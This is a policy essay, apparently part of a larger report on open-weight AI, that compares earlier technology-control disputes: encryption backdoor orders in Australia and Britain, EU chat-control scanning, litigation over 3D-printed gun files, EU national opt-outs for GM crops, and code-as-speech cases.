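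James Renwick, Australia's independent reviewer of security laws, reported in 2020 that agencies had so far relied on voluntary requests and issued no compulsory notices. He recommended that an independent tribunal approve such notices and that Parliament tighten the definition of a systemic weakness. The absence of notices may mean that the limit worked, or that companies cooperated because they knew a notice could follow. Outsiders can't tell because requests are confidential. Australian technology firms had argued, as American ones did in the 1990s, that foreign customers would stop trusting their products. This did not persuade either major party to vote against the bill.

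### Britain's secret order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 also allows technical capability notices, but without Australia's limit on systemic weakness. The home secretary issues a notice with a judicial commissioner's approval, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a British demand for a backdoor to Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage on the user's own devices, so that Apple cannot read the contents even under a warrant. Rather than weaken the feature, Apple closed it to new users in Britain that month, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). British users therefore lost protection against thieves who break into Apple's servers, as well as against the police.

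The Post reported that the order covered Apple's customers worldwide, which drew in the US government. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) recounts that President Trump compared the order to "something that you hear about with China". Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. One question was whether Britain had broken an agreement with the United States that neither country may use to target the other's citizens.

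In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to the "protected encrypted data of American citizens". In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users. American officials had appealed to liberty on behalf of Americans, and Britain's change benefited Americans but not British users.

British ministers refused for almost two years to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple one. It found that confirming this would tell adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere, but it did not consider whether the notice was lawful. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the group and three other claimants, including the civil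 liberties organisation Liberty, brought their case in March 2025. The main hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

After the ruling, a government spokesperson justified the power by citing terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals, and compared it to a judge's warrant to search a house. The comparison is weak on one point, since searching one house doesn't require builders to stop selling good locks to everyone else. The spokesperson also said that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". European officials say similar things about cloud services and AI. Wanting control over foreign technology companies can lead a government to promote open software or to oppose encryption.

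### From mandatory to voluntary scanning in the European Union

The European Commission's May 2022 proposal would have let authorities order online services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. A service can find known images by computing a short fingerprint of each picture and comparing it with a list of known fingerprints. Detecting new images or grooming (an adult's approaches to a child for sexual purposes) requires software that estimates whether a picture or conversation is abusive. A server that receives only encrypted data can do neither, so the search would have to run on the user's phone before encryption. Engineers call this client-side scanning.

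The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, says matching known images is effective and protects privacy. A group of cryptographers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports both views. They partly concern different things, because matching images against a list makes far fewer mistakes than guessing whether a new image shows abuse. A program that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in a thousand would raise a million false alarms for every billion it checked. However accurate the matching is, a government could also add other kinds of picture to the list.

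In November 2023 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee voted 51 to 2 for a narrower law. Under this version, according to Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, courts could order a search only as a last resort, for a limited time, and against people or groups under reasonable suspicion. End-to-end encrypted messages would be exempt.

The member states, who negotiate in the Council, took two years longer. In 2025 Denmark tried to revive mandatory scanning, including of encrypted services, but gave up that autumn. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, attributes the retreat to strong opposition from several governments, including Germany's, and to fears of mass surveillance and conflict with data protection law. The Star's *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech* (2025) mentions a wider pushback against regulation led by President Trump. That pushback may have contributed,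 but the governments had been deadlocked since well before Trump returned to office.

The Council of the EU's position of 26 November 2025 replaced compulsory searches with voluntary ones. Services would have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse, and could go on scanning if they chose. An earlier Council paper had provided for a later review of whether to make detection compulsory. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, Magnus Brunner, the responsible commissioner, told Parliament that he was disappointed and preferred its version. Parliament's version would at least have allowed compulsory searches of suspects.

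Voluntary scanning has needed special permission because EU privacy law otherwise forbids services to search private messages. A temporary exemption had allowed it since 2021. On 26 March 2026 Parliament refused to extend the exemption, by 311 votes to 228, and it lapsed on 3 April. In July the Council sent the extension back to Parliament. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that 314 members voted to reject it again and 276 voted against rejection. The rejection failed because rejecting or amending the text at this stage took 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). But members passed an amendment excluding communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied".

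The amendment must therefore have won at least 46 more votes than outright rejection did. Some members were willing to allow scanning of ordinary messages but not of encrypted ones. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France called the exclusion "very broad" and regretted it, but consented so that scanning could resume. The exemption now runs until 3 April 2028.

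Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo voluntarily scan for online child sexual abuse, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). The Commission defends the practice by citing a more than 200-fold rise in reports of newly created abuse material and a twelvefold rise in reports of grooming over three years, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Reports also rise when companies search harder, and the Commission names AI-generated material as one cause of the increase.

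Negotiators had not agreed on the permanent law by early December 2026. They had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, and at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted judges to approve searches of particular users, and only for known images. Ireland, which chairs the Council, then proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Government representatives met on 2 December, and the last round of talks was set for 8 December.

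### Who was able to refuse

The reasons officials gave don't explain why the results differed. They cited terrorism or child abuse in all four disputes. The European proposal concerned only child abuse, perhaps the hardest reason to oppose in public, yet the liberty argument has done best in EU legislation.

One difference is how many institutions had to consent. A European law needs both Parliament and a large majority of governments. Four countries that together have more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block it, and Germany alone has nearly 19 percent. Opponents therefore needed to convince only some of the people with a vote. In Australia they had to convince one of the two big parties, both of which feared looking weak on terrorism. Britain kept the existence of its order secret, so nobody could lobby against it.

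European opponents also had more legal support. The Council's own lawyers warned in 2023 that the Commission's plan risked violating the right to privacy. In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of Parliament who negotiates for the Greens, defends Parliament's firm position on the same ground, saying that courts would strike down any text allowing mass surveillance. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand that the messaging service Telegram decrypt messages, partly because complying would have weakened encryption for all users. Britain is bound by the same human rights convention, but secrecy has kept its order from being tested for nearly two years. Australia has no national bill of rights under which a court could strike the act down.

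Companies could also refuse, though this hurt their customers. Apple appears to have complied with the British order by withdrawing the feature from British users. That kept it from building a back door for the rest of the world, and gave the government roughly the access it had asked for.

The compromises also differ in how easily a determined official could get around them. Europe's exclusion of encrypted messages names a specific technology, so anyone can check whether a rule respects it, and its opponents have to delete the wording to avoid it. Australia's limit depends on a judgement about risk that a few people make in private.

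## Files for 3D-printed guns

Cody Wilson, a Texas law student who wanted to publish designs for working guns, had a harder case to make than campaigners for encryption, who could argue that it mostly protects the people who use it. His group, Defense Distributed, has been in court over its files since 2015, arguing that posting them is a form of speech. Of the earlier disputes, this one is closest to the dispute over open weights, because the files can be dangerous when used, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall them.

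### The Liberator and the State Department

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer, and a computer-controlled milling machine cuts one out of a solid block. Either can make gun parts from a digital file. Defense Distributed began posting such files in 2012, free to anyone in the world. They included the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, and the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. The lower receiver holds the other parts together and is the only part that federal law treats as a firearm, so it normally carries the serial number.

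Americans could already make an unnumbered receiver at home for their own use. Davis (2016) noted in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, the main appeals court opinion in the first lawsuit, that this would stay legal whoever won. The government objected to foreigners getting the files, and on 8 May 2013 the State Department asked Defense Distributed to take them down. Firearms and the technical data for making them were on the munitions list, which had once included encryption. The department reasoned that posting such data where foreigners could download it was an export and needed prior approval.

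Defense Distributed removed the files and applied for permission, and the department took nearly two years to answer. It decided that six of the posted files and several new ones needed approval, according to the legal website Lawfare.

### The 2015 lawsuit

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, sued the government. They argued mainly that the approval requirement violated free speech, and also claimed violations of the right to bear arms and of due process. They called the requirement a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. The government answered that criminals abroad could use the files to make untraceable guns and get around the laws of American allies.

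The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction that would let them publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the appeals court upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the plaintiffs of their right to publish only until they won the case, whereas wrongly granting it would let them post new files that foreign websites would keep online "essentially forever".

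The plaintiffs thought the restriction was absurd because the Liberator files were still on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Davis replied that Defense Distributed had more files to release, including instructions for milling metal rifle receivers. On that reasoning, the fact that files can't be recalled once released was a reason to restrict the ones that hadn't been released yet.

Judge Edith Jones, in dissent, objected that even a short loss of speech rights is an irreparable injury. She also denied that publishing information at home amounts to exporting it, and noted that in nearly forty years the State Department had never enforced these controls against an internet posting. Her first point exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning, because almost anything posted online is permanent, and a government that can plausibly claim danger would therefore win the comparison of harms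 nearly every time, whether or not its rule was constitutional. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech.

### The settlement and the 2020 rule

The Trump administration at first defended the restriction. In November 2017 the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* urged the Supreme Court not to take the case and cited "grave harm to national security". A footnote mentioned plans to move ordinary commercial guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, a change that might end the approval requirement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

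The State Department then settled, although the government had won at every stage. In the settlement, made public in July 2018, it agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. The files went back online on 27 July. Mainly Democratic attorneys general from eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the arrangement. President Trump wrote the same day that selling plastic guns to the public "doesn't seem to make much sense". More states joined the suit, and in November 2019 Lasnik set aside the State Department's decision because it had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained its change of mind.

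The order did not stop Defense Distributed from giving files to Americans by other means. From August to November 2018 it mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards.

In January 2020 the administration published rules moving most commercial guns to the Commerce Department. Gun makers had wanted this for years, because Commerce licences are simpler and cheaper. But the rules still require a Commerce licence to post a file for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, on the open internet in a form ready to feed into a printer or milling machine. Lasnik blocked the transfer of the files too, until an appeals court overruled him in 2021, ruling that Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions. President Biden's campaign had opposed the transfer to Commerce, but his administration left the rule on files in place.

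American export rules leave most published information alone, including open weights, but for gun files the government made an exception.

### New Jersey's law and the rulings of 2026

States restricted the files separately. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing them for residents' use, and that November the legislature made it a crime to give them to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence. The law covers digital models that can be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun, magazine or other component, and it defines "printer" broadly enough to include milling machines. The offence carries five to ten years in prison. Edwards (2026) explains in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, written for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, that a website's host could face charges even if its server were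 in Texas or overseas. Delaware passed a similar ban in 2021, and California introduced civil penalties in 2023.

Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020. But it now refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, according to the appeals court's opinion on the New Jersey law, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

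That case took almost eight years to get there. Defense Distributed sued in Texas, and the judge sent its claims against New Jersey to a court there. The appeals court for Texas ruled the transfer unlawful and had the judge ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused three times. The choice of court mattered to Defense Distributed because several judges on the Texas appeals court, including Jones, had shown sympathy for its speech claim.

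On 12 February 2026 a different appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld both the refusal and the dismissal of the case. Judge Krause held that the constitution can protect computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses to express anything. Judges must consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The plaintiffs had listed file formats without explaining what most of the files did, and had turned down a chance to add detail.

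Defense Distributed maintains that its files already meet any sensible test. It argues that they are "mere information stores", much like blueprints, and make nothing until a person adds software, a machine, materials and judgement. Model weights also do nothing until someone runs them. On the broader question of how far code counts as speech, the Third Circuit's answer conflicts with an older ruling from another appeals court.

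Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, overstates the result in the title of its article *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The judges dismissed the complaint for lack of detail and left open whether a better one might succeed. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) plays down the result by attributing the loss largely to "legal technicalities", though the new test will also make later cases harder to win. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida applied it in refusing temporary protection to CTRLPew, another publisher in the field, as Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) acknowledges.

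Defense Distributed and its co-petitioners filed that petition in August, asking the Supreme Court to decide where the case belongs and when code counts as speech. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court asked it to in September. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) lists the state's opposition on 25 November. By early December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

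### Gun kits are a separate matter

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold a 2022 Biden administration rule on physical gun parts, holding that the Gun Control Act of 1968 allows it. The rule treats certain kits and unfinished frames and receivers as firearms, so their sellers need a licence, must mark them with serial numbers and must run background checks on buyers.

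Commentators sometimes conflate the two subjects. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting the rule, welcomed its application to "modern 3D-printed gun kits", but the kit the justices examined most closely was a box of factory-made parts. The table compares the rule with those on files.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| State Department controls, enforced against gun files from 2013 | Posting gun-making data online without approval | Sharing the data with Americans in the United States |
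| New Jersey law, 2018 | Giving digital gun models to unlicensed people in the state by any means | Written information about guns, and licensed manufacturers |
| Commerce Department rule, 2020 | Posting machine-ready gun files on the open internet without a licence | Sites that admit only Americans in the United States |
| Federal kit rule, 2022 | Selling certain kits and unfinished parts without a licence, serial numbers and background checks | Files on their own |

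The justices decided only what the 1968 act covers. In August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas held that the kit rule violates the Second Amendment and is unconstitutionally vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports that O'Connor relied on a colonial tradition of making guns at home. His injunction protects Defense Distributed, which sells parts and publishes files, and present and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). So far, the plaintiffs have had more success claiming a right to make guns than a right to publish the files.

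### What gun identity brought to the dispute

Defense Distributed says its purpose is to promote "popular access to arms", so gun owners had a reason to support it even if they didn't care about software. The Second Amendment Foundation joined both lawsuits over the files and brought members who wanted to receive them. In 2016 almost all the outside briefs supported the plaintiffs' general position, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, backed their first petition to the Supreme Court. Gun-rights news sites cover the case as a gun-rights case, although its main legal question concerns computer code.

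The same community also provides money. Defense Distributed sells a desktop milling machine, the Ghost Gunner, and unfinished metal receivers for it, and the Second Amendment Foundation is a membership organisation. The court records do not show how much sales or membership income contributed to the cost of the litigation.

Identity also gave the campaign determined opponents. According to the petition, New Jersey's attorney general named Wilson and his supporters at the signing of the state's law and warned, "we will come after you". Everytown Law asks readers to imagine people downloading a gun in their basement with no background or age check. An appeal to the freedom to publish does little to answer that worry and may even strengthen it, because the plaintiffs want the files to reach people without official checks.

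Which party held office clearly affected what the government did. The Obama administration demanded that the files come down, the Trump administration settled, and Democratic officials led the effort to undo the settlement. The pattern extends beyond files. In August 2026, Trump's Justice Department allowed a Texas ruling that limits enforcement of federal firearms registration law to take effect (Deese 2026, *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful*).

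The change of administration partly explains the settlement, though Trump's lawyers had defended the restriction for most of his first year. The speech argument cannot explain it, because the plaintiffs had made that argument since 2015 and had kept losing. The final rule did not depend on the party in office, since Trump's Commerce Department kept the control on machine-ready files and Biden's administration did not change it. Judges did not divide neatly by party either. Ronald Reagan appointed both Davis and Jones, who took opposite sides in 2016.

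Commercial interests may explain which part of the rule survived. Gun manufacturers wanted easier exports and got them in 2020, but they had little to gain from files that let people make guns instead of buying them. No large industry pressed for unrestricted posting of the files, as software companies had for encryption in the 1990s.

### Whether the restrictions kept files out of reach

The Liberator files never disappeared. By the time the State Department's letter arrived, users had downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times, according to Jones's dissent. In its petition, Defense Distributed refers to "millions of downloads" of everything it posted in 2012–2013 and 2018. Both figures appear to come from the company, and they don't measure how many guns were made, since many people were probably just curious.

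The restrictions had more effect on new files. Defense Distributed posted nothing new online between the 2013 letter and the 2018 settlement, and its screening now turns some visitors away. But anyone who passes the screening can send the files on, and designers elsewhere can publish their own. In 2020 a loose online network called Deterrence Dispensed released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon whose main designer lived in Germany. It avoids commercial gun parts, which are hard to buy in much of Europe, and is far more useful than a single-shot pistol.

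Police recoveries are the closest thing to a measure of actual use, and they have risen. Police recovered and asked ATF, the federal firearms agency, to trace 1,629 suspected homemade guns in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. Those totals combine printed guns with guns built from kits, which probably account for most of the increase. Everytown gathered figures on printed guns alone from about twenty police departments, which recovered roughly 30 in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. Some of that growth may come from officers learning to recognise printed guns, and printers also became cheaper and better in those years. The figures show that people printed guns despite the restrictions, but not how many more would have done so if the files had been easier to find.

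Local officials have also begun to target physical supplies. In October 2026, San Diego County sued a maker of filament, the plastic that 3D printers use, over marketing tied to printed guns (Edwards, 2026, *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*). A court that cannot retrieve a file from The Pirate Bay can still order a company to change how it sells plastic.

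## Genetically modified crops and national opt-outs in the European Union

In the European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, governments and campaigners appealed to sovereignty and identity to keep a technology out, whereas the cypherpunks and Defense Distributed appealed to freedom to help one spread. The governments and campaigners won a national opt-out, which since 2015 has let a member state stop its farmers from growing an EU-approved GM crop without having to show that the crop is dangerous.

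### One approval for the whole Union

MON810, a maize developed by the American company Monsanto, carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through maize stems. The EU approved it for cultivation in 1998. A company that wants to sell genetically modified seed applies once for the whole Union. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks, the Commission proposes a decision, and national representatives vote on it. Passing or rejecting the proposal requires a qualified majority, which takes account of countries' populations. If neither side has one, the proposal goes to an appeal committee. If that committee has no qualified majority either, the Commission may approve the crop on its own, according to a research note from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

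Neither supporters nor opponents of GM approvals could usually get a qualified majority. From October 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM products, because a group of five governments held up approvals and the Commission did not override them. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, call this moratorium a political decision to wait for stricter rules. Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved, using a safeguard clause that allows a provisional ban when new evidence of risk appears.

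The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In a ruling published on 29 September 2006, a WTO panel found that the moratorium had existed and had caused undue delay. It also found that the safeguard bans in six countries did not rest on proper risk assessments, according to the summary in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). The panel did not accept uncertainty as a justification for the bans, because it saw no sign that there was too little evidence for an assessment.

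The ruling had little effect on GM farming. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and the complainants had not challenged the EU's right to require approval, as Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* (2006) reported of the interim version. The panel made no recommendation on the moratorium because the EU had ended it in 2004 by approving a sweet maize. Canada and Argentina later settled with the EU, but the US Trade Representative's page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the case as pending.

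But the ruling exposed the governments' difficulty. Trade rules and EU law both required them to justify a ban by pointing to a danger, and EFSA kept finding none, though the governments' main objections were not about danger.

### Choice, tradition and seed

One objection was that a country should decide for itself what grows on its land, which is a direct appeal to sovereignty. About 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM products in 1997, and Hungary's 2011 constitution names GM-free farming as a means of protecting health. In 2009 Austria led a group of governments that asked the Commission to let each state decide on cultivation. The argument has a weakness as a defence of freedom, because a national ban takes the decision away from any farmer who wants to plant the crop.

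The appeal to farming tradition was about both identity and money. Scotland's government said that GM crops would damage the country's "clean and green brand", according to *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs*, a page from the NFU, the farmers' union of England and Wales. That brand is part of a national self-image, but it also helps sell whisky and salmon. Organic growers had the more concrete worry that pollen from a neighbour's GM maize could reach their crop and cost them their premium price.

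The third argument concerned the companies that sell the seed. La Via Campesina, an international movement of small farmers, popularised the term "food sovereignty" in 1996. At a 2007 meeting in Mali, the movement and its allies defined the term to include the right of peoples "to define their own food and agriculture systems". Activists in the movement objected that GM seed is patented, so farmers may not freely save part of their harvest to replant, and that a few foreign companies own most of the patents. A company that sells maize resistant to a weedkiller may also sell the weedkiller.

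For MON810, this argument is weaker than it sounds. Farmers who grow hybrid maize already buy new seed every year because the offspring of hybrids yield less, and much of that seed already comes from multinational companies. Patents matter more to plant breeders, because European plant variety rights let any breeder use a rival's protected variety to develop a new one, while a patent might not allow this.

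Like Gladstein, who wants dissidents to have open-weight models, activists against patented seed object to depending on a supplier who keeps control after the sale. He and the activists reach opposite conclusions about the technology because only patented seed comes with that control. A farmer's nearest equivalent to an open-weight model would be an unpatented variety that anyone may replant and crossbreed, which food sovereignty activists generally favour.

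### How a state opts out

The Commission proposed a national opt-out in July 2010, after governments asked for one. The Council took four years to agree on a position. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015), gives a state two ways to prevent a crop from being grown on its territory.

Under the first option, while an application is pending or up for renewal, a state may ask the company to leave all or part of the state's territory out of the approval. The state must ask within 45 days of EFSA's opinion and need not give a reason. The company then has 30 days to refuse, and if it does not answer, the exclusion takes effect.

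If the company refuses, or the state did not ask in time, the state may impose its own ban once the EU has approved the crop. It must then have compelling grounds, and the directive lists these examples:

- environmental policy;
- town and country planning;
- land use;
- social and economic effects;
- keeping GM material out of other products;
- agricultural policy;
- public policy, though not as the only ground.

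The ban must be proportionate, must not discriminate, and must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. A state therefore cannot argue that a crop kills butterflies if EFSA has found that it does not. It can instead say that it wants to preserve a certain kind of landscape, or that keeping GM and ordinary maize apart on a small island would cost too much. It must send the draft ban to the Commission and wait 75 days, but it does not have to follow the Commission's comments.

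The legislators thus left the scientific assessment to the EU and gave states separate grounds that scientific evidence could not refute. This also avoided the problem in the WTO case, where governments had presented political objections as findings about risk.

The opt-out lets a state ban the growing of GM crops but not the import or circulation of GM products, so livestock farmers kept their feed. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly from countries where farmers grow GM varieties. In April 2015 the Commission proposed letting states ban the use of GM food and feed as well. Parliament rejected the proposal that October by 577 votes to 75, and many members feared it would bring back border checks inside the single market. Countries whose governments spoke of independence from foreign seed companies continued to rely on American and Brazilian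 crops to feed their pigs and chickens.

### Nineteen states and no change in the fields

For crops already approved or awaiting approval, states had until 3 October 2015 to use the first route, and 19 of the 28 did. Seventeen asked to exclude their whole territory, though Germany made an exception for research. Belgium asked to exclude only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Together the requests covered about two-thirds of the EU's farmland and population, according to *Europe rejects GM crops as new report highlights 20 years of failures* (2015) by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food.

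MON810 was the only GM crop that farmers could legally grow in the EU, and they grew it in Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania, none of which opted out. AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015) therefore concluded that the opt-outs would not change what farmers were growing. Some opt-outs also took almost nothing away from farmers. Scotland is too cool to grow much maize for grain and has no serious corn borer problem, so its farmers had no use for MON810. Italy and France do have the pest, so farmers there lost a useful way to control it.

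The companies accepted the requests, although they could have refused without giving a reason. Monsanto accused Latvia and Greece, which made the first requests, of ignoring science but agreed to exclude their territories. It had little to gain by refusing, since the governments could then have imposed bans. In 2013 it had already announced that it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new GM crops in Europe. EuropaBio, the biotechnology industry's lobby group, complained that the directive let states reject approved products on non-scientific grounds and would weaken the single market.

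Farmers in the countries that grow MON810 kept their right to plant it, and Spanish farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares in 2015, over nine-tenths of the EU total. Their choice of GM crops did not grow, however, and access to newer varieties still depended on a vote in Brussels.

### What the opt-out failed to settle

Legislators had expected the directive to make EU approvals easier, reasoning that a government that could ban a crop on its own land would no longer need to block it for everyone else. But governments went on voting as before. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments had opposed the GM maize 1507, according to Greenpeace's *Distrust over EU GM crop approvals grows*. In March 2017, with the opt-outs in place, a majority again voted against 1507 and a similar maize, Bt11, though EFSA had concluded that both were as safe as conventional crops. Farmer's Weekly's *EU countries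 opt-out of GM crop cultivation* observed that the Commission was back where it had been before the opt-out. The Commission approved neither crop, and MON810 is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow.

These votes suggest that the governments wanted more than national choice. Some opposed GM crops anywhere in Europe, or did not want to tell their voters they had helped approve one. Sovereignty was a reason to let each country decide, but not to stop Spain from growing maize 1507.

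The directive did settle the bans' legal position. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer charged with planting MON810 despite a 2013 national ban. The judges held that a state could not use emergency powers to ban the crop without evidence of a serious risk. By then, however, Italy had opted out under the directive, which does not require such evidence.

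Opponents of GM crops were less sure that the bans were secure. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament warned that the legal framework was not "watertight" and that companies might sue. Winter (2016), in *Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants*, thought the opt-out might become a model for trade law, allowing countries to restrict a product for reasons other than health and the environment. But exporters have had little reason to challenge the opt-out at the WTO because it does not restrict imports.

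Because of the directive, the EU lost its uniform market in seeds and some farmers lost a tool against the corn borer. The directive probably did not drive the seed companies away, since Monsanto had already pulled back.

### Gene-edited plants

Tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding any from another species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these newer methods fell under the GM rules. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union that belongs to La Via Campesina, had brought the case with other groups. In July 2023 the Commission proposed lighter rules that divided the plants into two categories.

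Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. Everything else is category 2, including any plant designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, however small the change. The table compares the final rules with those for older GM crops.

| | Older GM crops such as MON810 | Category 2 | Category 1 |
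|---|---|---|---|
| EU approval after a risk assessment | Yes | Yes, with flexible data requirements | No, only a check that the plant qualifies |
| GM label on food | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes | Yes, "NGT-1" |
| National opt-out from growing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use in organic farming | No | No | No |

The opt-out survived for category 2 only because member states insisted on it. The Commission's draft would have abolished it for that category (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2023)411*), and Greenpeace (2024) objected that this encroached on the states' right to ban cultivation. In March 2025 the member states put the opt-out back into their negotiating position, and negotiators kept it in the deal they reached that December. Parliament adopted the law on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the Commission's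 *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

Governments restored the opt-out after the first draft had removed it, which is good evidence that they valued national choice. But they gave it up for category 1, which will probably include most gene-edited crops. Legislators reasoned that plants equivalent to conventional ones should be subject to the same rules. Bans would also be hard to enforce, because laboratories cannot tell some of these plants from conventionally bred ones. An inspector can test a field for MON810 and have the crop destroyed, but a state that banned category 1 plants would have to rely on paperwork.

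The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) uses the language of independence to support these techniques, which it says could contribute to the Union's "strategic autonomy". The Commission now promotes open AI models in similar terms. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists less dependence on imports among the benefits to farmers. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organisations and cooperatives, called Parliament's vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Opponents, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

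Worries about seed companies continued in a dispute over patents. Parliament had voted in 2024 to ban patents on all gene-edited plants, but the final law permits them. Applicants for category 1 status must disclose the patents they know of, and the Commission will oversee a voluntary code under which patent owners would license their patents on fair terms. Legislators also urged every state to let breeders use patented plants to develop new varieties. If small breeders still cannot get access, the Commission is to consider further legislation.

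## Legal rights built on the freedom argument, from code as speech to the right to compute

The EU's opt-out gave governments a power based on the sovereignty argument. In the United States, campaigners have tried to use the freedom argument to win rights that people can enforce against governments. They have asked judges to treat computer code as speech, which the First Amendment protects, and state legislators to recognise a "right to compute". Several courts have agreed that code can be speech, but they have often upheld limits on it. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in 2025.

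### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper about it, instructions in English, and the source code, which is the program as a programmer writes it. A computer can run source code only after another program translates it into object code, which consists of ones and zeros. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any of the three forms. He sued, and in June 1995 the department relented on the paper.

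In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. Fletcher replied that if any practical function removed First Amendment protection, officials could require licenses for ordinary speech as soon as computers obeyed spoken commands.

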